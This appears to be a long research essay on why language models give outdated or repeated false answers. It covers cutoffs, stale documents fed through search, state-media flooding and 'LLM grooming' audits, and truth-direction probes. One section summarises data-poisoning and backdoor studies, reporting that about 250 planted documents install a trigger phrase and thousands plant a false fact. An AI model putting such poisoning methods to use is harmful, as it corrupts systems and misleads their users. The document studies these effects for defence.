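More recent models also give outdated answers, but on some subjects they invent answers much more often than they give outdated ones. In *norregel*, Nicolaysen (2026) asked models for amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law on particular dates between 2001 and 2026. Each rule's history is public, so Nicolaysen could separate outdated values from other wrong ones. The table shows results for 880 questions.

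| Model | Correct | Outdated | Otherwise wrong | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 6.5% | 46.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.9% | 11.2% | 44.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.1% | 8.8% | 37.3% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.7% | 5.5% | 81.6% | 1.2% |

Only about one in eight of Opus 5.5's wrong numbers was an outdated value. Most of the others never appear in the rule's recorded history. Half of the outdated answers were no more than a year old. This is roughly what we would expect for figures that change every year, because no value stays in force long enough to accumulate much text. The errors here seem to come from too little text rather than too much old text. The one-in-eight figure slightly understates the share of outdated answers, because in 219 of the questions the previous value was the same as the correct one.

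One would expect models to give more outdated answers about rules that changed after their cutoff, but Nicolaysen doesn't consider the evidence for this robust. Across five models, the outdated share of answers with a usable number was 17.8 percentage points higher for these rules. However, these rules also have more past values, so a random guess is more likely to match one. When Nicolaysen counted only the most recent differing value as outdated, the gap fell to 3.9 points (95% interval −3.6 to 12.7).

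Opus 4.5 and 4.6 have the same stated cutoff, but Opus 4.5 gave no usable answer to 30 of 36 questions about values after that date, compared with only one for Opus 4.6. Nicolaysen counts refusals as unusable answers, so Opus 4.5 may have declined to guess, which would have been the better response.

Questions about who holds an office or job are closer to the example at the start. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six older open models who led governments, coached teams, chaired organisations or owned companies in a given year. When asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, for instance, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel, who had left in December 2020, almost two years before the model's training cutoff.

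A user can't rely on a model's uncertainty to spot outdated answers. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether several measures of uncertainty could separate facts that had changed since training from facts that hadn't. In a random pair of one changed and one unchanged fact, the measures gave the changed fact the higher score about half the time, which is no better than chance. This makes sense if confidence follows the training text, because text from before a change usually gives no sign that the change is coming.

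### Retracted and revised findings

When a journal retracts a paper, there is often no newer finding that replaces it and comes to be mentioned more often. Suppose 300 texts cite a finding before its retraction. The journal publishes one notice, 20 other texts mention the retraction, and some authors keep citing the paper because they don't know it was retracted. The texts that treat the finding as valid may then always outnumber those that report the retraction.

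In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. In 82% of cases, GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted. The error rate was 84% for Gemma 3 27B and 88% for DeepSeek R1 72B. Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, the reasons it gave were often wrong.

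The models rarely made the opposite mistake. Working from titles and abstracts, they made only 28 false claims of retraction across 34,070 articles that no journal had retracted. So an answer of "retracted" is strong evidence of a retraction, but "not retracted" lowers the odds of one by only 12 to 18%. Thelwall chose high-profile cases, which people presumably write about more than most, so the models might do even worse on ordinary ones.

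When official advice goes out of date, a new guideline usually replaces it. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. For example, doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack to patients whose hearts still pumped normally. Twelve models answered almost perfectly on medical reversals that happened years before their training. On recent medical reversals, accuracy fell to 61% for a small Qwen model, 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. The old and recent reversals involved different questions, so the recent ones may also have been harder for other reasons.

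### What search changes

Searching the web can give a model information from after its training cutoff. For *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) wrote questions about news from November and December 2025. GPT-5.2 answered 21.5% correctly without search, 74% when it could make up to five searches and open up to five pages, and 90% with OpenAI's own search service. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% with the researchers' search tool and only 40% with Anthropic's, so the benefit depends heavily on how the search works.

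These questions concern new events whose answers don't change, so there was usually no old answer to compete with the right one. Zhang and colleagues also ran an older test, FreshQA, without search. GPT-5.2 scored 47.4% on its 154 questions about fast-changing facts and 72.2% on the whole test. The researchers counted only correct answers, so it isn't clear how many errors were outdated facts.

Search can also lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, because it may return an old page. Ahmed and colleagues gave models a single outdated document on questions the models had answered correctly without it. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. In a comparison of prompts, telling models to trust the document raised the rate of switching to a wrong answer from 30% to 66% for a Llama model and from 37% to 75% for a Qwen model.

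Ahmed and colleagues then kept the old document the same and changed only the date of the question, so that the advice was still valid in one version and superseded in the other. The models' answers changed little. This is partly reasonable, since the two dates alone don't establish whether a guideline from 2015 still applies in 2022. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. But whoever wrote the old guideline couldn't have known when it would lapse, so this information has to come from a later source.

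Ranking newer documents higher reduced the harm by a modest 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. But a copied page often shows the date it was copied rather than the date of the original.

### Forgetting as an aid to inference

Old information builds up for people too, but they forget some of it. In *How Smart Forgetting Helps Heuristic Inference*, Schooler, Hertwig and Herzog (2012) build on a 2005 model by Schooler and Hertwig to argue that forgetting can improve judgment. For example, forgetting an old phone number keeps it from getting in the way of the new one. The mnemonist Solomon Shereshevskii, who remembered almost everything, had to make an effort to forget lists of words he no longer needed.

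Their model uses ACT-R, a general computer model of the mind. Each exposure to a name leaves a trace that weakens with time, and the traces add up to the name's activation:

activation = ln(Σ t^−d)

Here t is the time since each exposure and d is the rate of decay, which ACT-R modellers usually set at 0.5. When d is 0, nothing fades and activation depends only on how many exposures there have been. Applying the formula to the office-holder, and assuming that a person's exposure to each name is proportional to the number of texts, the successor's activation overtakes the predecessor's after

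10 / (2.5^(1/(1 − d)) − 1) years

where 2.5 is 1 + 1,500/1,000.

| Rate of decay (d) | Time for the successor to draw level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 years |
| 0.25 | 4.2 years |
| 0.5 | 1.9 years |
| 0.75 | 3 months |

Forgetting some names, though not all, can also help a person who knew every one. In the earlier example of 100 cities, someone who recognised half of the names did better than someone who recognised them all. It helps that people tend to forget the smaller cities, because large ones come up often enough to renew the memory.

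Forgetting can make it easier to tell which of two names comes to mind faster, as long as the person still recognises both. In ACT-R, retrieval time falls exponentially with activation. If it is e^(−activation) seconds, the retrieval times for names with activations of 3 and 4 differ by only 31 milliseconds, but by 233 milliseconds after both names have lost 2 units of activation. The students in Hertwig and colleagues' study could usually judge which name they had recognised faster only when the difference was more than about 100 milliseconds.

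Schooler and colleagues explain why memory might fade in this way. The longer it has been since a word appeared in a *New York Times* headline, the less likely it is to appear on a given day, and people's memory for the names of cancelled television shows declines similarly. This shows that old information is less likely to be needed, but not that it is less likely to be true. Paris is still the capital of France even if nobody has mentioned it for a year, and a false rumour stays easy to remember if people repeat it every week.

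Standard pretraining has no close counterpart to this decay. Developers usually shuffle the text, so a page from 2010 has about as much influence as one from 2025. They could instead train on texts in order of date, since later training tends to weaken what a model learned earlier. That would also weaken facts that are still true but appear mainly in old texts. Two milder options are to continue training on recent text or to count recent sources more than once, as the Pile's developers did with Wikipedia. In the office-holder example, developers would have to count the texts from the successor's first year seven times for claims naming the successor to outnumber those naming the predecessor by the end of that year.

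Labeling each training text with its date could instead let a model learn which answer belongs to which year without losing the old ones. Models can retain old answers even without such labels. When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 2 to answer as of 2010, its score for that year rose to as much as 2.8 times the original model's. A model that still has the old figure and can tell when it applied is more useful to someone who needs the tax rate for 2015.

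## When repetition is produced in order to mislead

Text can mislead by accident, because writers make mistakes or prefer unusual subjects, or because it was written before something changed. But if people and language models tend to treat claims they encounter often as true, anyone who wants a claim believed has a reason to repeat it. The number of texts containing the claim then depends partly on how much effort and money someone has put into spreading it.

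Suppose half of the true claims on some subject appear in at least 100 texts, but only 5% of the false ones do. Appearing in at least 100 texts then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which would raise a claim's probability of being true from 50% to 91%. Now suppose someone pays to get a fifth of the remaining false claims into at least 100 texts. The ratio falls to about 2, and the same evidence raises the probability only to 68%. Paying for this makes sense only because people and models judge claims by how often they appear, so their use of the cue makes it less valid.

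The further ahead the true answer is, the more texts it takes to mislead people or models that rely on frequency. If 10,000 texts give the true answer and 200 give a false one, it takes more than 9,800 additional false texts to make the false answer the most common. If three texts give the true answer and none give the false one, four are enough. Someone with a fixed budget can therefore change far more answers on obscure subjects, where frequency was already a weak guide.

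Some organisations have planned such work in detail. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* summarises a Bloomberg investigation of leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under American, British and EU sanctions. One plan called for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, edited monthly to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms. The documents describe a proposal and don't show that it worked. Ordinary businesses also pay for influence over chatbots. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 companies that help clients' pages get retrieved, cited or summarised by AI systems.

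### Three routes to a model's answers

An operator can publish many copies of a claim across the web, which makes it appear more often in future training text. They can also write about data voids, which are subjects with little other coverage. Or they can place text where a chatbot's web search is likely to find it, which can work within days because no one has to retrain the model.

One campaign may do all three. The best-known suspected example is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Yet one of its English-language sites had only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit,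 inferred that the network was probably meant for AI models rather than human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". The small audience is consistent with this, but the network may instead have tried to attract readers and failed.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the false claim, 48.2% refuted it and 18.2% did neither. In 56 answers, the chatbot linked to false stories on the network's sites.

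A second audit, a few weeks later, found much less repetition. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions. They put each question to each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited the Pravda network in 34 answers (8%), but used it to support a false claim in only four.

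Much of the difference could come from the questions. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although Ukraine's president had not banned Donald Trump's social media platform, and six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists no answers to this question that cited the Pravda network. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a caveat urging caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. NewsGuard didn't publish separate results for its three kinds of question, so its 33.6% figure is weak evidence of how chatbots answer neutral ones.

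The 5% figure is also uncertain. It is based on 13 questions, and three of the four chatbots nearly always gave the same verdict when a question was repeated, so the 416 answers contain much less information than answers to 416 different questions would. About two thirds of the answers that supported a false claim came from one chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Developers may also have reacted to NewsGuard's report before the second audit.

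Alyukov and colleagues argue that the chatbots cited the network because of data voids. Of the 34 citations, 14 came in answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 in answers to questions modelled on particular Pravda stories, such as one asking whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. None came in answers to the three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. Reputable news outlets have covered the topics of those three questions thoroughly.

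This is reasonable evidence that missing coverage matters, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but think the Pravda network doesn't, because it republishes material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. However, a network that republishes material indiscriminately will fill many voids without targeting them.

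### Audits from 2026

Figures from later audits also vary widely, depending on the questions asked. The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit that assesses news sites, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%.

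A model can repeat a claim without endorsing it. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the same question included a simple "yes" and a statement that there was no evidence. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. That is about 20% and 34% of all their answers. GDI deliberately chose data voids, so these rates don't measure how often an ordinary user would be misled.

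The think tank Demos tested five models on material from a sanctioned Russian group, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the group's claims, 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% refuted them. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a blog post, accepts that chatbots sometimes go along with leading questions but objects that the report doesn't show Russia designed the websites to influence AI.

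| Audit | What it asked about | Answers | Repeated or supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 claims, with neutral, leading and malicious wording | 450 | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions, some broad and some narrow | 416 | 5% |
| Miller, Perry and Devine for Demos, 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned group | 3,000 | 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | 256 | 70% and 71% |

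The figures don't form a trend, because the audits used different questions, models and definitions. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is more favourable, concluding that the chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions that NPR and NewsGuard wrote about recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia.

The language of a question can also affect a model's answer. 24 Kanal's *Заставляют врать о войне* describes an audit that tested six models on seven Russian narratives in three languages. DeepSeek-V3 gave right or partly right answers to all the questions in English and Ukrainian, but supported Russian propaganda in 29% of its Russian answers, or two of seven. Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, repeated Kremlin narratives in 86% of its Russian answers. Once, it first generated a true answer about the massacre in Bucha, then replaced it with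 a refusal, so repetition in text can't fully explain its behavior.

### Learned in training or found by search

A chatbot can repeat a false claim because the model learned it in training or because a search has just returned it. NewsGuard's report describes both, but its examples suggest that the claims came from search. In an audit that NewsGuard published on 6 March 2025, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February, which was far too recent to have been in the training text. A direct test would compare the same chatbots with and without search, but neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues did this.

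NewsGuard regularly tests chatbots on false news claims, and its results also suggest that search plays a part. NewsGuard (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers had meanwhile given chatbots access to the web and made them refuse fewer questions. Fewer refusals could also have raised the number of false answers, so search may not account for the whole increase. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate at just over 28% in January 2026, but for a different set of claims.

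The best evidence about training comes from a study of Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of an open training corpus for documents that shared long passages with news the state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million, which was 1.64% of the Chinese documents and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the proportion was as high as 24%.

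Commercial models seem to have learned from such text. When Waight and colleagues gave several models the first ten words of a distinctive 20-word phrase from state media, the models completed it 3% to 10% of the time. The researchers also trained Llama 2 further on scripted news to test the effect on its answers. After 6,400 documents, when asked in Chinese about China's government, the model in almost 80% of cases gave a more favourable answer than the original. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect in the same direction.

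Commercial models also answer more favourably in Chinese. In a blind comparison reported by Waight and colleagues, nine people judged the Chinese answer more favourable than the English one 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries, models' answers were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This correlation could have causes other than press freedom, such as differences in what ordinary people write. The studies measured how favourable the answers were, not whether the models treated false claims as true.

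State media may have more influence in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media supply up to 17.8% of the Uyghur text in web data used for language models.

### How many documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 planted documents were enough to train models to produce meaningless text whenever a trigger phrase appeared. This number was enough for every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much other text as the smallest. In a related experiment, further training on clean text weakened the planted behaviour.

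Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* misreads this result when it says that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger phrase, not factual claims. The phrase occurs only in the planted documents, so those documents supply every example of what should follow it, however large the corpus is.

A false claim about a well-covered subject competes with true ones, which become more numerous as the corpus grows. Suppose 250 planted documents give a false answer and one ordinary document in a million gives the true one. In a corpus of 100 million documents, the false answer appears in 250 of the 350 relevant documents, or 71%. In a corpus of 2 billion, it appears in 250 of 2,250, or 11%. In a data void, where no other document answers the question, its share is 100% at both sizes. We therefore expect a planted claim to behave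 like a trigger only in a data void, though Souly and colleagues didn't test this.

Tests with false facts have used more text. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on documents that treated an invented fact as true. The models typically began to accept the fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible facts needed more. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 250, because the researchers used models that had already finished their original training.

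A model may also state a planted claim without consistently acting on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each fact. In direct comparisons with the true capital, the models favoured the false one at least 95.8% of the time. In a separate game, a model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was among four named cities, and a fixed rule used its answers to select one of eight cities. The rule selected the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true statements.

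The gap between the two results is partly due to the design, since the game's rule can correct one wrong answer out of seven. But counting only the false capital's wins understates the damage from false training. Gemma-2-9B chose the right capital 61.7% of the time after false training, compared with 88.1% after truthful training, and many of the extra errors were cities that the training had never named as the capital.

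Tian and Rizoiu also used a real rumour from the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, when Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related matters and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. After a model was trained on the posts, 15 of its 36 answers included the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 answered prompts that didn't mention arson. The models' answers often repeated the claim of arrests without the number, so a search for "183" would have missed much of what the models had learned.

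In this experiment, the posts made up 1.76% of the additional training text, far more than one rumour's normal share of a whole corpus. The result shows that models can learn a false story from ordinary posts, but not how many posts that would take in pretraining.

### Repetition without a deceiver

Copies can accumulate even when nobody intends to mislead, as when many outlets run the same news agency report. Independent outlets may also take quotations from state media. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media* estimates that about a quarter of the quotations Radio Echo Moscow used after state media had were used because state media had used them. Someone who came across the same quotation in both places might think it had two sources, a mistake people often make with repeated opinions.

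Citations can form a loop. An encyclopedia article makes a claim, a journalist copies it without naming the encyclopedia, and an editor then cites the journalist as evidence. The claim now seems to have two sources, although nobody has checked it. Planted claims can enter trusted text in a similar way. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found links to the network's sites on Wikipedia. Developers often include Wikipedia more than once in a model's training data, so a claim that appears there may get extra weight.

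Language models can create a loop of their own when people publish the models' answers and developers train later models on them. Suppose 60% of the texts on a question give one answer and 40% give another. If a model always picks the most likely answer, and people publish as many of its answers as there were original texts, the first answer's share rises to 80%. If a new model is trained on all this text and its published answers double the total again, the share rises to 90%, although no one has contributed new evidence.

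A model that sampled its answers in proportion to the text would on average leave the share at 60%. But the number of texts would still double each time, so anyone who counted them as independent would become too confident. The danger is greatest on obscure subjects. If a model invents a birthday for someone nobody has written about, and a website publishes it, the next model may find only that date.

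### What copy detection can restore

Removing duplicate text reduces the effect of flooding, because it brings a claim's frequency closer to the number of people who wrote about it themselves. Waight and colleagues found their 3.1 million documents by comparing sequences of five words. Only 12% of the documents came from known government or news domains, so blocking those domains would have missed most of them.

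Removing duplicates helps much less in a data void. If the only texts on a subject are 500 copies of a false report, removing 499 of them leaves one false report and nothing to contradict it. The model has fewer chances to learn the claim, but a search engine can still find the remaining copy.

Methods that compare wording miss paraphrases. For example, "Police arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales" and "In New South Wales, more than 180 people were under arrest for arson" make the same claim but have no five-word sequence in common. These methods also miss translations, and language models make both easy to produce.

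Software could compare meanings instead, but independent writers who give the same answer also produce texts with the same meaning. Removing all but one of those texts would discard the agreement that makes frequency informative. To tell copies from independent agreement, a developer has to know where each writer got the claim. Claude traced the sources in the Volnoye case and noted that every report it had found led back to the Russian defence ministry. This method also works on paraphrases, but only if writers name their sources.

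Developers can also exclude sites or subjects. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers block known propaganda domains in every language and filter Russian text by topic. Blocking domains can miss propaganda because, as NewsGuard points out, the Pravda network keeps adding domains and its claims also appear on the sites it copies from. Filtering by topic catches more, but it may also remove accurate text and so enlarge the data void.

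GDI tested Claude with and without a list of 191 excluded sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for one answer with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), but the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. Blocking a site doesn't supply the missing information, which is why Alyukov and colleagues recommend more support for journalism and research on neglected subjects.

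## Whether models can tell that a familiar claim is false

Developers can't remove every widely repeated falsehood from training text, so it matters whether a model can reject a false claim that appeared there many times. To do so, the model would need information about truth that doesn't depend on how familiar the claim is, and it would have to use that information when it answers.

### What sounds true and what is true

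A model that judges statements by plausibility will reject true ones that sound false, such as "a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there," and accept false ones that sound true, such as "frogs are reptiles."

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested how models judged surprising truths and common misconceptions at different points in pretraining. They used saved versions of OLMo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Apertus, with 8 and 70 billion. Each prompt began with labelled statements that were obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. It ended with one of 287 surprising truths or 277 common misconceptions, and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "true" and "false". They averaged the results over four random choices of the labelled statements.

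The models switched back and forth between following what is true and following what sounds true, even after trillions of tokens of training. Such switches can be abrupt. In another test from the same study, the answers to a series of example sums were 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model had to solve the next sum instead of continuing the sequence. OLMo 3 32B was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The swings on true and false statements may be smaller.

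This doesn't look like ordinary noise, because the models' accuracy on ten common benchmarks was stable throughout. Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and general ways of answering compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training text determines which one the model uses. They steered the results of the test with sums by choosing the text for further training, but didn't try this with the true and false statements.

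The switching could also happen without the models gaining or losing knowledge. The labelled examples are all obvious, so they are equally consistent with judging whether a statement is true and judging whether it sounds true. A model could know throughout that frogs are amphibians and only sometimes use the fact. A general shift towards answering "true" could also contribute to the switching, since it would raise the score on surprising truths and lower the score on misconceptions.

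### Errors that look like correct recall

Even when a model gives a wrong answer, its internal computations might show that the answer is wrong. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for such a sign in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They turned facts from Wikidata into 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". "Chicago" would be a wrong answer, since Obama was born in Honolulu, but text often mentions Obama and Chicago together. A model that gives "Portland" as the birthplace of someone who rarely appears in its training data is probably guessing.

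To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the place where the model predicts the answer. If this changed the model's probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as based on an association with the subject. They classed all other errors as unassociated, or roughly, guesses. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 association errors and 7,381 guesses. The table shows how the mix varied with the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views.

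| Subject's popularity | Correct | Association errors | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Low popularity is a good warning that the model may be guessing. Popularity doesn't help identify association errors, because they and correct answers both become more common as the model learns more about a subject. There were about 3.7 correct answers for every association error among the most popular subjects and about 5 among the least popular, though the second figure is rough because the 1% used to calculate it is rounded. So if an answer is either correct recall or an association error, the subject's popularity is no reason to think the answer is correct.

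Other signs have much the same problem. For each one, Cheang and colleagues measured how often a correct answer would score higher than a wrong one, with both picked at random. Chance is 50%. The table shows the results for LLaMA. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text.

| Sign | Correct answers and guesses | Correct answers and association errors |
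|---|---|---|
| Subject's popularity | 87% | 48% |
| Probability of the answer | 86% | 49% |
| Best of three probes | 93% | 69% |

The researchers also trained LLaMA to refuse questions on which it had guessed, while still answering those it had got right. It then refused 82% of new questions on which it had previously guessed. But it refused only 28% of those on which it had made association errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had answered correctly. Training it instead to refuse questions that had produced association errors raised its refusal rate on new questions of that kind to only 33%.

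Association errors resemble correct answers partly because of how the study defines them. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the subject at least as much as a typical correct answer does. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found the same similarity when they disturbed other parts of the computation. The models were also small and had to complete a sentence without reasoning first.

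The errors in this study come from names that often occur together, such as Obama and Chicago, and presumably few texts state outright that Obama was born there. A falsehood that many texts do assert might be even harder to detect. A model can clearly register familiarity without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a measure of internal activity separated famous athletes from obscure ones with a score of 97% to 100%.

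### Directions that separate true statements from false ones

Other researchers have found what seems to be a representation of truth inside models. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied the activations of LLaMA-2 models as they processed simple statements. Activations are lists of numbers, so each statement corresponds to a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If true statements tend to lie further along some direction in that space than false ones, it is called a truth direction. One way to find it is to subtract the average position of the false statements from that of the true ones.

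Such a direction might only reflect how probable the text is, so Marks and Tegmark included statements containing "not". After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although "France" makes the statement false. The table shows the correlation between whether a statement is true and the log probability the largest model gave it.

| Kind of statement | Without "not" | With "not" |
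|---|---|---|
| Which country a city is in | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| What a Spanish word means | 0.95 | −0.89 |

Some probes were trained on text that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance when true statements tended to be less probable than false ones. But in the two larger models, probes trained on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The models' activations therefore contain information about truth that the probability of the text doesn't capture.

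The models appear to use this information. When Marks and Tegmark shifted a 13-billion-parameter model's activations for false statements along a truth direction, the model tended to label the statements true. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 makes the model as confident as it is about true statements, the best direction scored 0.85. But a direction based only on the probability of text scored 0.70. The test used statements about Spanish words without "not". Among these, the true statements are nearly always the probable ones, so the result is weak evidence that the model was using truth in particular.

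Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, so they accept that they can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) raises the same concern about probes in general. The results with "not" show that the direction doesn't simply follow how often a wording appears. It could still follow how often a claim is made, since a model could classify "Paris is not in France" as false because so many texts say that Paris is in France.

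To distinguish truth from familiarity, we need false claims that appeared often in a model's training data. *Believe It or Not* created such claims by training models on thousands of documents that presented invented facts as true. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements then classified the invented facts as true and the real facts they replaced as false. The probes therefore seem to detect what the model has learned to treat as true. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) interprets such probes similarly and finds that they help predict whether a model will withdraw a wrong answer. They could therefore reveal when a model's answer conflicts with what it has learned, but would miss a falsehood it has learned thoroughly.

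A model could develop a truth direction without any special access to the facts. The earlier experiments on types of author suggest why: separating truthful sources from untruthful ones helps a model predict text. When Joshi and colleagues trained models on artificial data, a probe could predict whether a model would answer truthfully, but this was harder when the data contained no generally truthful group of authors.

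Later tests disagree about how widely one direction applies:

- **Negation.** Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed each of the 32 layers, or stages of computation, in Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on statements without "not" got those with "not" almost exactly backwards. It worked on both in the middle layers.
- **Size and capability.** In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes carried over to statements with "not" on all six topics in Llama-3.1-70B and on none in Llama-2-7B.
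- **Kind of task.** *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that different tasks had unrelated directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found directions that worked across all its domains, but only by training on all of them. Narrower probes missed cases where a model lied to please the user.

Familiar wording also makes true and false statements easier to separate. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typing errors to statements, changed their word order or translated them. On a set of simple statements in their original wording, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores fell as the wording became less probable, even though the researchers retrained the probes on the altered statements. So a model's internal information about truth may be least clear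 when a claim has unusual wording.

### Whether models learn which sources to trust

A model could reject a familiar claim if it had learned that the claim's sources are unreliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether ordinary training can teach this. They trained Pythia-2.8B on definitions that linked made-up names to famous people, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters.

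The training text also contained questions and answers about the made-up names. Definitions with the first tag always matched these answers, so if one defined "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. Definitions with the second tag never matched them. In a second stage of training, the model saw new definitions, some with the first tag and some with the second, but no questions or answers. It later answered questions about the new names more accurately when their definitions had the first, reliable tag.

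The model had therefore learned to learn more from one source than from the other. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it grew with model size and with how well the tags indicated reliability. But when the researchers asked the model directly whom a made-up name stood for, its answers were even better for a third, new tag than for the reliable one. They couldn't explain this result, which makes it less clear that the model had learned to rely more on the reliable source.

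Developers can also label real text with its source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting a document's web address before its text. The paper suggests that models may learn to prioritise useful sources, or may merely organise the text better. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens matched one trained on 100 billion without addresses. Adding document quality scores, which are closer to reliability labels, gave no noticeable benefit. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed labels could speed up training but coarse ones didn't. These results concern general performance, so they don't show that models trained on labelled text are better at rejecting repeated falsehoods.

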